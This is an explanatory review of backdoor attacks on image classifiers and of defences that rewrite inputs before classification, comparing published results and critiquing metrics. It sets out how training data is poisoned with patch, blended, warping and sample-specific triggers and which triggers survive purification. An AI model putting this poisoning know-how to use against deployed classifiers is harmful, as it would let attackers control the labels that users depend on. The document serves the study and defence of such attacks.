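# Rewriting images before classification to disable backdoor triggers

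## How image backdoors work and what rewriting the input is meant to achieve

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixels and outputs one label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. A backdoor is a hidden rule inside such a network. The network works as its users expect on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a certain pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the network outputs a label that an attacker chose in advance, called the target label, more or less regardless of what the picture shows.

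Input purification leaves a suspect classifier unchanged and rewrites every image before classification, for instance by blurring it or having a second network repaint it. This is meant to stop the trigger from working while keeping the object recognisable, so that the classifier outputs the true label. Many other defences instead inspect or repair the network, or try to detect the triggered images.

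### How training creates the backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack that later work still uses as its baseline. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger onto the copies, gives them the target label and trains the network on the original and stamped images together. Training fits the network's outputs to the given labels. In the stamped copies, the object helps little in predicting the label, because a stamped image of a 3 and a stamped image of an 8 can have the same label, whereas the trigger predicts it every time. The network therefore learns to classify images by the object they show, unless the trigger is present, in which case it outputs the target label.

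Gu and colleagues first tested their backdoor on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the unaltered images. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a different target digit. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. On images stamped with the trigger, they gave the target label at least 99.91% of the time. A buyer who ran the usual check, testing the network on clean images, would find nothing wrong.

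Gu and colleagues then tested backdoors on photographs of American traffic signs, using three triggers, one of which was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs stamped with a trigger as speed-limit signs. A real stop sign near their office, with a real Post-it on it, was also classified as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the trigger, close to the 90.0% of a network without a backdoor. But when the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked the accuracy for each class might have noticed this drop without learning its cause. Inside the backdoored networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger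 was present.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping step as a single formula:

x' = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ trigger

Here x is the clean image, x' is the triggered one, and ⊗ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The grid α holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and colour channel, which sets how far the trigger replaces the image there. If α is 1 inside a small corner square and 0 elsewhere, the formula pastes an opaque sticker in the corner. If α is 0.2 everywhere, an image pixel of brightness 200 under a trigger pixel of brightness 50 becomes 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, a change that is easy to overlook.

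### The families of triggers

The opaque sticker is a patch trigger. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, a typical patch is a 3×3 square in a corner, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels.

Blended triggers spread a faint pattern over the whole picture. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise, each blended at a single strength α across the entire image. The attacker can keep α low in the training images, which a person might inspect, and raise it at test time, because the success rate grows with α. Against a face recognition system with about 600,000 training images, 115 poisoned ones could be enough for a success rate above 80%. Someone standing in front of a camera can't easily mix a pattern into every pixel, so Chen and colleagues also tried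 accessories as triggers. With a pair of purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90%.

Inspecting a training set poisoned in these ways may reveal wrong labels, such as a frog labelled "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, avoided this by poisoning only images that really belong to the target class. This hardly works by itself. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack exceeded 50% success for just one class, because a network that can recognise the bird can classify the image without learning the trigger. They therefore made the poisoned birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used a generative network to move the picture slightly towards another class; the other added a small adversarial perturbation, a change of pixels computed to raise a classifier's error. "Label-consistent" refers to the training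 labels, and the trigger can still be a corner pattern. One version places mirrored copies of the pattern in all four corners, so that flipping the image leaves the trigger in place.

A warping trigger distorts the image rather than adding anything to it, so the stamping formula does not describe it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) lays a coarse grid of control points over the picture (4×4 in its experiments), gives each point a small random shift, and interpolates these shifts into a smooth displacement for every pixel. The attacker generates this distortion once and applies it to every triggered image. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping. Nguyen and Tran therefore gave a fifth of the training images a slightly different distortion and kept their true labels, which forced the network to learn the attacker's particular warp. On CIFAR-10, the network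 correctly classified 94.15% of clean images and 93.55% of images with other warps, and the attack succeeded on 99.55% of triggered images. Human inspectors made wrong judgements 28.0% of the time with WaNet's images, against 7.7% or less with four older kinds of trigger.

In all of these attacks, every triggered image can carry the same trigger. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, define a sample-specific attack as one in which no two images share a trigger. They use an encoder network, of the kind that hides messages in photographs, to write a short string into each image as faint noise that depends on the image. On 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. When they put the noise made for one photograph onto another, success fell to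 23.3%. On a set of celebrity faces, the same swap still worked 98.1% of the time, and they suggest this may be because faces have so much in common. A trigger can therefore vary from image to image even when the backdoor depends little on those differences. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) use a generator network to make a different trigger for each input, and include a cross-trigger test in training to enforce that a trigger made for one image does not work on another.

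### The position of the defender

Gu and colleagues consider a user who sends a network design and data to an outside company and gets trained parameters back, and a user who downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task. Other users never have a copy of the network and instead send images through an interface and receive labels. A company that trains its own network is not safe either. Chen and colleagues point out that an insider on the data-collection team can slip a few dozen images into the training data.

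*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) assumes a strict black-box defence. The defender can send images to the classifier and read its predictions, but has no access to the parameters or the training data, has no prior knowledge of the attack, and cannot tell which incoming images carry a trigger. These limits rule out many other defences, such as removing suspicious neurons or filtering the training set, but the defender can still rewrite the input, which requires neither the parameters nor the training data. Because the defender cannot tell triggered images from clean ones, they have to rewrite all of them, and any damage from the rewriting also affects the clean images, which are presumably the great majority. If the rewriting relies on another network, the defender also has to trust that network, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge about the image-tagging model in their own method.

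An alternative is to detect triggered images and discard them. Yu and colleagues object that detection leaves the trigger in the image, which doesn't help a user who needs that image. How much this matters depends on the application. If a face recognition system at a door rejects a suspicious photograph, the visitor can show a badge instead, so a detector may well be enough there. But a car that discards an image of a stop sign because of a sticker on the sign still needs the true label in order to stop.

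### Counting successes and failures

Three rates describe how a defence performs. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free images that the classifier labels correctly, after purification if a defence is in use. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the target label. Purified accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered images that receive their true label after purification.

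The abbreviations differ between papers, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Yu and colleagues use PA for "poison accuracy". *Mask and Restore* (2023) calls the same measure BA, but Li and colleagues' work on sample-specific triggers uses BA for accuracy on benign images, which is CA.

In a made-up example, a tester has 1,000 images, none from the target class. Without triggers, the classifier labels 920 correctly before rewriting and 890 after, so the defence lowers CA from 92% to 89%. The tester then adds the trigger to all 1,000 images and counts the labels again under several treatments.

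| Treatment of the triggered images | Target label | True label | Another wrong label | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Careful rewriting | 20 | 850 | 130 | 2% | 85% |
| Heavy rewriting | 0 | 370 | 630 | 0% | 37% |
| Replacement by a plain grey square | 0 | 111 | 889 | 0% | 11% |

Replacing every image with the same grey square is the limiting case. The classifier then gives every image the same label, and as long as this is not the target label, the attack success rate (ASR) is zero. Judged by ASR alone, this would be a perfect defence, but with nine equally common classes, only one image in nine would be labelled correctly.

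Published results include milder cases of the same thing. Yu and colleagues tested ShrinkPad, which shrinks an image slightly and pads it back to full size at a random offset, against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. ASR fell from 100% to 0.56%, but PA reached only 36.85%, so more than 60% of the triggered images received a label that was neither the attacker's nor the true one. The rewriting itself caused many of these errors, since CA also dropped, from 87.96% to 59.14%. Accuracy was still 22 points lower on triggered images than on clean ones. The backdoor can hardly have caused this gap by forcing the target label, because that label appeared so rarely. More likely, the faint pattern, still spread over the shrunken picture, made the object harder to recognise.

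ASR also depends on whether the test images include the target class. Turner and colleagues, like Li and colleagues in their work on the stamping formula, compute it only over images from other classes, because classifying a dog as "dog" is no evidence of an attack. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, does not exclude the target class. Applied literally to ten equally common classes, it would give even a flawless defence an ASR of about 10%.

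For PA the effect is the opposite and makes an undefended classifier look better than it is. Yu and colleagues report an undefended PA of exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10 for several attacks with an ASR of 100%. If every triggered image receives the target label, the classifier is correct only on images that truly belong to the target class, which are a tenth of the set, so the 10% does not show that the network resisted the trigger. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic signs of unequal size, the same effect gives 5.70%. In *Mask and Restore* the undefended figures lie between 0.0% and 0.9%, as expected if the test leaves out the target class.

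Yu and colleagues include the target class when they compute PA but leave it out of ASR. This can be inferred from their results against one patch attack on CIFAR-10, where their method reaches a PA of 90.76% with an ASR of 0.11%. Only 90% of the images belong to other classes, so at least 0.76% of the whole set must be correctly classified target-class images, and counting those would have pushed ASR above 0.11%. Including the target class makes little difference to PA for a defence that works well, but it can add up to ten points for one that fails, which matters when comparing figures from different papers.

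### The two conditions for purification

To lower ASR and raise PA together, the rewriting must change what the backdoor responds to while keeping what the classifier needs to recognise the object. Yu and colleagues call these aims trigger removal and semantic preservation. The trigger does not strictly have to be removed, however, because it can remain visible and still fail to activate the backdoor.

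Li and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be sensitive to its trigger's position and brightness. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 black-and-grey patch in the bottom right corner, then changed only the patch's position in the test images. Moving it two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, while brightening them had no effect. Rewriting an image therefore works only if it changes the trigger in a way the backdoor is sensitive to, and a defender who has never seen the trigger can only guess what that is.

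Some backdoors are less brittle. The Post-it on the stop sign worked through a camera. WaNet's success rate stayed near 100% when Nguyen and Tran photographed warped images from a screen, often under poor conditions, even though its training might be expected to make it fragile because it teaches the network to ignore warps close to the trigger warp.

The object must stay recognisable to the suspect classifier, because the defence relies on that classifier's label. A network trained mostly on sharp, full-size pictures may not recognise a blurred or shrunken dog that a person could identify at once.

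How much the two conditions conflict depends on the trigger. A corner patch leaves almost the whole image untouched, so a rewrite that damages only that corner does little harm to classification. A blended pattern covers the object itself, so any process strong enough to disturb the pattern is likely to disturb the object too. A warping trigger slightly shifts the image's own pixels, so there is no added pattern to remove. Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers can get around purification with triggers that adapt to the input or withstand transformations.

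## Learned rewriters, from the autoencoder of 2017 to model reprogramming

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, put a second neural network in front of the suspect classifier to rewrite its input. They consider a company that buys a trained classifier, perhaps with its parameters locked in hardware, and has clean images of the right kind but may not have labels for them. Rewriting the input requires neither labels nor changes to the classifier's parameters. Liu and colleagues also tried detecting suspicious inputs and retraining the classifier, but both require labelled images, and retraining also requires parameters that the buyer can change.

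### Squeezing the image through a bottleneck

Their second network is an autoencoder, which learns to output a copy of its own input. Its first half, the encoder, reduces the image to a short list of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that list. The narrow layer in the middle is the bottleneck. Training adjusts the network to lower the reconstruction loss:

E = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

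Here xᵢ is one of n training images, f(xᵢ) is its rebuilt version, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two over all pixels.

Because the bottleneck holds fewer numbers than the image has pixels, the autoencoder can't copy arbitrary pictures. It can accurately reconstruct only the variations that are common in its training images, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes in a handwritten digit. It hasn't learned to encode patterns that never occurred in training, so the decoder should turn them into something more familiar or blur them. This isn't guaranteed, because the loss covers only clean images. Training therefore doesn't penalise reproducing a trigger, and a trigger that looks like ordinary image content could well get through.

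Liu and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with ten backdoored classifiers, one for each target label. The classifiers were meant for handwritten digits, and the trigger was the digit 4 printed in computer fonts rather than a patch added to an image. Printed 4s activated the backdoor 99.2% of the time, and 9.8% of the time after an autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits had rewritten them.

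In the remaining 9.8% of cases, the label probably matched the backdoor's target by coincidence. If the backdoor had no effect at all, the ten classifiers would give a printed 4 the same label, apart from small differences in training, and that label would be the target of exactly one of them. The average over the ten would then be 10%, almost exactly the measured figure. Consistent with this, the backdoored classifiers gave the same output on rewritten triggers as a classifier without a backdoor in 96.8% of cases.

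They did not measure PA, which here would be the share of rewritten 4s labelled "4". Some of the rebuilt images were so distorted that a person could not tell which digit they showed. The backdoored classifiers' average accuracy on clean digits fell from 97.77% to 95.41%.

In the same paper where they moved a patch by a few pixels, Li and colleagues re-tested the autoencoder on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. On VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, attacked with a BadNets patch, it reduced ASR from 100% to 2.1% and CA from 91.9% to 86.4%. Across two network designs and three attacks, it reduced ASR to between 1.7% and 2.7% and lowered CA by 4.7 to 6.6 points. Even the "blended" trigger in this test was a faint 3×3 square, so the results don't show how an autoencoder handles a pattern spread over the whole picture.

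Accuracy probably falls because the bottleneck discards fine detail whether or not an attacker put it there. Omitting a detail of only a few pixels adds little to the reconstruction loss, whether that detail is a bird's beak or a trigger. The classifier then has to label a smoother picture than those it was trained on. This may also explain why accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, since a few strokes can describe a digit but not a photograph of a frog. A wider bottleneck would preserve more of both the beak and the trigger.

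### Keeping the shapes and discarding the textures

*ConFoc* (Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava, 2020) chooses to discard an image's style (colours and textures) and keep its content (the shapes of objects), whereas an autoencoder discards whatever detail it cannot encode. The paper argues that a backdoored network recognises a trigger by its content and style together, so the trigger should lose much of its effect if the network ignores style.

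To separate content from style, they use VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet. They start from random pixels and adjust them until one of VGG16's layers responds as it does to the original image, which reproduces the original's content. To add another picture's style, they also match that picture's Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of a layer's channels responds together, summed over the image. Because of this sum, the matrices capture textures but not where they are.

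This resembles input purification, but restyling the input did not stop the attacks by itself. The defence worked only after Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava retrained the suspect classifier on a small set of clean images, each in its original form, in a content-only form and in several borrowed styles. They used 1.67% to 10% as many images as the original training set contained. The defender needs labelled clean images and must be able to change the classifier's parameters, so the method cannot protect a black-box model.

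Retraining with the largest of these sets cut the traffic-sign classifier's ASR against a white-square trigger from 93.81% to 0% and raised its PA from 8.37% to 96.51%. But retraining on the same clean images without restyling gave the same ASR and PA. The extra styles mattered more for face recognition with very few clean images. With a square trigger and the smallest set, PA was 96.09% with the styles and 82.94% without them. The researchers did not test blended triggers, which they thought required too powerful an attacker.

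Once the defender has retrained the classifier, restyling the input is optional, and it did not clearly improve the results. ConFoc mostly shows that a modest amount of clean data can repair a classifier whose parameters the defender can change.

### Rewriting the image and the labels together

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, leave the classifier's parameters unchanged and examine why rewriting lowers accuracy. They increased the strength of two defences, ShrinkPad and one that repaints hidden regions with a masked autoencoder, against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. ASR fell, but so did CA. Plots of the classifier's internal features show clean images moving further from their original positions as the rewriting became stronger. A defender who doesn't know which features belong to the trigger has to change all of them, including those the classifier needs.

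Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the attacker's trigger from the classifier, then trains a rewriter to remove it. Its success depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. In tests, one such method, BTI-DBF, recovered a corner patch and cut the attack success rate to 5.60%. For a blended Hello Kitty picture, it reconstructed something quite different, and the attack success rate was still 61.52%.

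Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical account of the trade-off:

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

The left side is the average change in the classifier's output probabilities when rewriting turns an image x into x̃. K is the number of classes, and α here depends on how closely x̃ is tied to x, not on blending strength. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the features of the original and rewritten images, roughly the least average distance needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. They conclude that a rewriter that keeps the features almost unchanged to protect accuracy cannot change the output for triggered images much.

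As stated, the inequality is false. Suppose the rewriter replaced each image with another drawn at random from the same collection. The distribution of features would stay the same, so the right side would be zero, yet the classifier's output would change whenever a truck replaced a cat. The proof picks the two classes whose probabilities change most for each pair of images, then wrongly treats those classes as the same for all pairs. It is true, and enough for their argument, that if rewriting barely moves an image's features, the classifier's output for that image barely changes. To stop a backdoor, the rewriter therefore has to move the features of triggered images a long way.

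A large move would normally change the label of clean images as well. REFINE handles this by changing what the labels mean. It takes the idea from model reprogramming, in which an engineer reuses a trained classifier for a new task by learning a change to the input and reinterpreting the output. In REFINE, the new task is the original one with the labels shuffled.

The defender first fixes a random one-to-one remapping of the labels in which no label stays the same. In one example from the paper, the classifier's output "airplane" becomes the final label "cat", "cat" becomes "ship", and so on for all ten classes. A rewriting network must then turn every photograph of a cat into an image that the classifier labels "airplane". This network is a U-Net, an encoder and decoder with extra connections that carry fine detail past the bottleneck. Older reprogramming methods only add a learned pattern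 around the image. When Chen and colleagues tried this as a defence, it left the trigger in place and lowered CA by more than 15 points.

To train the U-Net, the defender collects unlabelled clean images and takes the suspect classifier's own labels for them as provisional labels. This is reasonable because the backdoor is inactive on clean images. Training then lowers a loss with two parts:

L = L_ce + λ L_sup

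The first part, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log yᵢ over a batch of images, where yᵢ is the probability that the whole chain (U-Net, classifier and remapping) gives to the provisional label of image i. It is low when the final output agrees with what the classifier said about the original image. The second part is a supervised contrastive loss:

L_sup = −Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [ exp(x̃ᵢ·x̃_p/τ) / Σ_a exp(x̃ᵢ·x̃_a/τ) ]

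P(i) is the set of other images in the batch with the same provisional label as image i, p runs over that set, and a runs over every image in the batch except i. The dot product x̃ᵢ·x̃_p measures how alike two rewritten images are, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss falls when rewritten images of one class resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Varying the weight λ between 0.2 and 1 made little difference.

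Chen and colleagues tested REFINE with ResNet-18, another standard classifier, against seven attacks. Besides familiar ones, these include PhysicalBA, which uses a patch trained to survive changes such as those a camera introduces; BATT, whose trigger is a rotation of the image by a certain angle; and Adaptive-Patch, which is designed to make triggered images harder to tell from clean ones inside the network. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results as CA / ASR in percent, with and without label remapping.

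| Attack | No defence | U-Net without remapping | Full REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.70 / 100 | 91.23 / 70.76 | 90.92 / 0.68 |
| Blended | 91.10 / 98.76 | 90.59 / 75.30 | 90.65 / 0.51 |
| WaNet | 91.09 / 99.98 | 91.03 / 99.53 | 90.45 / 0.88 |
| PhysicalBA | 93.59 / 100 | 92.86 / 1.60 | 90.92 / 1.36 |
| BATT | 92.43 / 99.91 | 91.67 / 72.46 | 90.89 / 1.97 |
| Label-consistent | 92.30 / 99.74 | 91.88 / 69.15 | 90.57 / 1.25 |
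| Adaptive-Patch | 90.54 / 100 | 89.77 / 62.94 | 90.17 / 0.27 |

On 50 classes of ImageNet, the attack success rate was at most 2.71%. In Chen and colleagues' own results, clean accuracy rose for three attacks and fell for four, with the largest drop from 71.64% to 67.11%, although they write that it improved.

The middle column makes sense given how the U-Net is trained. Without remapping, a U-Net that copied its input exactly would reproduce all the provisional labels, since these are the classifier's labels for the same images. It would also leave every trigger intact. With remapping, a copied image always gets the wrong final label, so the network has to produce a different image.

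### Reading REFINE's attack success rate

The remapping can also lower ASR without removing the trigger. Suppose the attacker's target label is "airplane" and the trigger survives the U-Net intact. The classifier outputs "airplane" and the remapping turns this into "cat", so the attack counts as a failure even though the trigger has still caused an image of a stop sign or a dog to be mislabeled. A low ASR after remapping is therefore weak evidence that the trigger is gone. PA would be needed to determine whether it is, but the main results give only CA and ASR.

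The ASR gives weak evidence about whether the trigger survives. With CA near 91%, the classifier mislabels about 9% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 1% of images would get the target label even if the trigger had no effect. If the trigger survived in nearly every image, ASR should be closer to zero. Most of the figures in the table are around 1%, which is evidence against the trigger surviving in nearly every image but would fit survival in, say, a third of them. Chen and colleagues also plotted the classifier's features for one BadNets model. Triggered and clean images formed separate clusters before the defence and were mixed together afterwards, so the trigger probably does disappear in that case. There is less evidence for warps and blended patterns.

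They also tested an adaptive attack. The attacker knew the method and fine-tuned the backdoored classifier with a simulated U-Net and remapping, so that REFINE's loss would already be low before the defender began training. ASR stayed near 1% on both datasets, which they attribute mostly to the defender being able to choose a different remapping. That should hinder an attacker who needs one specific label, but an attacker who accepts any wrong label would not need to know the remapping. The experiment does not measure how often that second attacker would succeed.

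REFINE also fits the term "purification" only loosely, because people can't recognise anything in its rewritten images, and images of the same class come out looking alike. The U-Net seems to do much of the classification itself and encode the result in a form the old classifier can use. Results with a different kind of classifier, a vision transformer, also suggest this. Its CA on CIFAR-10 was only 66% to 69% without a defence and rose to between 73% and 80% with REFINE, which would be surprising if the U-Net were merely cleaning the input.

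An experiment on black-box access suggests that the defender often may not need the suspect classifier at all. Training the U-Net requires gradients, which a defender can compute only with access to the classifier's parameters. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate classifier to imitate the black-box classifier's confidence scores on clean images, and used the surrogate to train the U-Net. On the black-box classifier, the resulting defence had a CA between 87% and 90% and an ASR below 4%. But for six of the seven attacks, the surrogate without any defence already had a CA above 90% and an ASR of at most 4.30%, so the defender could have used it instead of the purchased classifier. The exception was WaNet, whose backdoor carried over to the surrogate with an ASR of 99.84%.

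The defence takes little compute compared with many generative methods. Training and testing the U-Net took about 37 minutes on one graphics card, and the trained network processed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 6.31 seconds.

### The need for clean data

Yu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, object that REFINE relies heavily on clean images from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, which a black-box defender rarely has. They did not include REFINE in their comparison, so they offer no measurements of this reliance. Chen and colleagues measure it, but only for a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10.

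In their main tests, the defender has plenty of data. When they cut this to 60% of CIFAR-10, CA was 89.53%, against 92.31% without a defence. At 20% (still 10,000 images, if the shares refer to the training set), CA fell to 83.93%, while ASR rose only to 2.21%. Having less data therefore mainly reduces accuracy on clean images, and a defender with a few hundred images would presumably lose far more accuracy.

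They then trained the U-Net on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and combines CIFAR-10's own pictures with shrunken ones from ImageNet. CA fell from 91.18% to 88.39%, and ASR was 1.40%. This only partly answers the objection. Unless Chen and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 pictures, which they don't mention doing, the U-Net still trained on some of the original data. The ImageNet pictures were also chosen to match the ten classes. A user who knows only that an online service labels skin lesions or traffic signs would have to assemble a comparable collection on their own.

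The objection therefore holds for the quantity of data, but whether it holds for the data's source is largely untested. The surrogate removes the need for the parameters but still requires clean images, as well as confidence scores, which some services don't provide.

The training images also have to be free of triggers. An autoencoder trained on images with a corner patch would learn to reproduce the patch. In REFINE, the suspect classifier would give such images the target label as their provisional label. The U-Net would then learn to make the whole chain output that label whenever the trigger appeared, which would restore the backdoor despite the remapping. A defender who collects images from the same place as the attacker's victims can't easily rule this out.

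All three methods assume that someone can supply clean images resembling those the classifier was trained on. The autoencoder and REFINE used tens of thousands in their main tests, while ConFoc used a smaller labelled set. Later defences avoid collecting data for each classifier by using diffusion models already trained on large general image collections. Simple geometric changes to the image need no training data.

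## Flipping, shrinking and padding the image

Li and colleagues re-tested the autoencoder on CIFAR-10 to compare it with Flip and ShrinkPad, two rewriters of their own that need no training. Flip mirrors the image left to right. Most attackers in the literature at the time used what Li and colleagues call a static trigger, the same pattern in the same place in training and test images. Li and colleagues developed both rewriters after asking whether the backdoor would still work if the pattern in the test image differed a little.

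### Moving and recolouring the trigger

They define a trigger's location as the bottom right pixel of the smallest box that contains the whole pattern, and its appearance as the colour and arrangement of the pixels inside that box. The corner patch that they moved and recoloured had black (value 0) and grey (value 128) pixels and appeared in a quarter of the training images. They tested the patch on two standard networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34.

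A shift of two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, more than halved ASR. This is a little surprising because a convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so a filter that responds to the patch in the corner should respond to it elsewhere too. Evidently the network's output also depends on where the response occurs. Nothing in training discouraged this, since the patch was always in the corner.

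When Li and colleagues changed the grey value instead, only darkening weakened the attack. At 0 the patch is a plain black square, so some loss was inevitable. This would make sense if the backdoor responds to the contrast within the patch and extra contrast doesn't weaken the attack. Turner and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks on a faint trigger that changed pixel values by only 16, then used the full-strength pattern at test time. Wherever the faint pattern had succeeded more than 20% of the time, the strong one succeeded almost always. Li and colleagues don't claim a general rule, because a trigger's appearance can change in many other ways.

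They also tried changing the whole image's appearance without moving anything, but this hardly worked. On ResNet-34, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels cut CA from 94.1% to 36.4% and left the ASR of BadNets at 100%. Random shifts in hue, contrast, brightness or saturation kept ASR at or above 92.6% for all three attacks tested. They therefore recommend spatial transformations, which can change both the trigger's location and its appearance.

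### ShrinkPad on a 32×32 image

A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can't move it alone, but can move everything. With a shrinking size of 4 pixels, ShrinkPad works as follows:

1. Resize the image from 32×32 to 28×28 by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones.
2. Choose a random position for the small picture inside a 32×32 frame. The four spare columns and four spare rows allow 5 × 5 = 25 positions.
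3. Fill the rest of the frame with black and send the result to the classifier.

A patch from the bottom right corner ends up in that corner only if the shrunken image is also placed at the bottom right of the frame, which is one of 25 possible positions. In the others, the patch is up to four pixels too far left, too high or both. In 21 of the 25 positions, it is off by two or more pixels in at least one direction, and two pixels is about the distance at which ASR had dropped below half.

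The patch changes even when it returns to its corner. Its width shrinks from 3 pixels to about 2.6, so it no longer lines up with the pixel grid. Suppose a row of the image ends in an ordinary pixel of brightness 100 followed by white, black and white trigger pixels (255, 0, 255). After plain bilinear interpolation along the row, its last three pixels are about 200, 55 and 237. The pattern is still visible, but its contrast is weaker and some of the picture has blended into it.

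### Results in 2020

Li and colleagues tested both rewriters against three attacks with "deer" as the target label. BadNets now used a black-and-white patch as its trigger, the blended attack used the same patch at a strength α of 0.2, and the label-consistent attack used a faint symmetrical pattern. The table gives CA / ASR in percent. For ShrinkPad-2, which shrinks the image by 2 pixels, they report only ASR.

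| Network and attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 (ASR) | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, BadNets | 91.9 / 100 | 91.0 / 1.1 | 22.7 | 87.6 / 1.6 |
| VGG-19, blended | 91.5 / 100 | 91.1 / 0.9 | 40.8 | 88.3 / 1.8 |
| VGG-19, label-consistent | 91.3 / 95.6 | 90.5 / 95.7 | 67.1 | 87.5 / 3.7 |
| ResNet-34, BadNets | 94.1 / 100 | 93.6 / 0.8 | 14.9 | 91.4 / 1.5 |
| ResNet-34, blended | 93.1 / 100 | 92.8 / 0.8 | 18.2 | 90.6 / 1.8 |
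| ResNet-34, label-consistent | 93.1 / 98.7 | 92.3 / 98.8 | 24.2 | 89.9 / 4.8 |

In all six cases, ShrinkPad-4 lowered ASR by more than 90 points and CA by between 2.5 and 4.3 points. Flip lowered CA by less than one point and did slightly better against BadNets and the blended patch, but it had no effect on the label-consistent attack.

Most of the 1.6% ASR that remains for BadNets on VGG-19 is probably ordinary error. The classifier mislabels 12.4% of clean images after ShrinkPad-4, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, they alone would give an ASR of about 1.4%. The low ASR also suggests that both interpolation and movement help disable the trigger. If all 25 positions were equally likely and the patch worked every time it returned to its corner, the ASR would be at least 4%.

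With ShrinkPad-2, the shrunken image measures 30×30 and has nine possible positions. In four of the nine (44%), the patch ends up within one pixel of its original place in each direction, compared with four of 25 (16%) for ShrinkPad-4. The patch also shrinks less. Both differences favour the attacker, and on VGG-19 the blended patch still succeeded 40.8% of the time. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new position each time. If success depends mainly on the position, five attempts with a 22.7% chance each would succeed at least once about 72% of the time.

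ShrinkPad had higher CA than the autoencoder in all six cases, by 1.2 to 3.9 points, but lower ASR in only three, although Li and colleagues write that it generally does better on both. They also compared ShrinkPad with two defences that repair the network. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that seem unnecessary for clean images, and Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger and uses it to repair the classifier. These defences brought ASR below 2% in 11 of 12 tests, although Fine-Pruning once lowered CA to 72.6%. Both require clean images and access to the network's parameters.

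### The trigger that survives mirroring

Flip fails against the label-consistent attack because the trigger has mirrored copies in all four corners, and flipping the image only swaps them. The flipped image is identical to a mirrored photograph stamped with the trigger, so ASR on VGG-19 was 95.7% with Flip and 95.6% without it.

The four copies may also explain why ShrinkPad-2 did so badly on VGG-19, with an ASR of 67.1%. Wherever the 30×30 picture lands, at least one copy is within a pixel of its usual place in each direction. But a single shrunken copy in the right place seems not to be enough. ShrinkPad-4 still puts one copy exactly in its own corner in four of 25 positions, and its ASR was only 3.7%.

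Flip is also limited to tasks where mirroring an image doesn't change its correct label. A mirrored "turn left" sign, for example, becomes a "turn right" sign. CIFAR-10 is a favourable test in this respect because mirroring doesn't change the class of its images, such as frogs.

### The order of augmentation and stamping

Turner and colleagues copied their pattern into four corners because they were worried about data augmentation, not to defeat Flip. Data augmentation is the common practice of training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the images so that the network learns to tolerate such changes. The backdoor behaves very differently depending on whether augmentation happens before or after the attacker stamps the trigger.

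Li and colleagues augmented each image before stamping the trigger on it, by adding a 4-pixel border and cutting out a random 32×32 window. A dog could therefore appear up to four pixels from its original place in any direction, but the patch always covered the same nine pixels in the corner. The network learned to recognise shifted dogs but not to respond to a shifted patch, and ShrinkPad relies on this difference.

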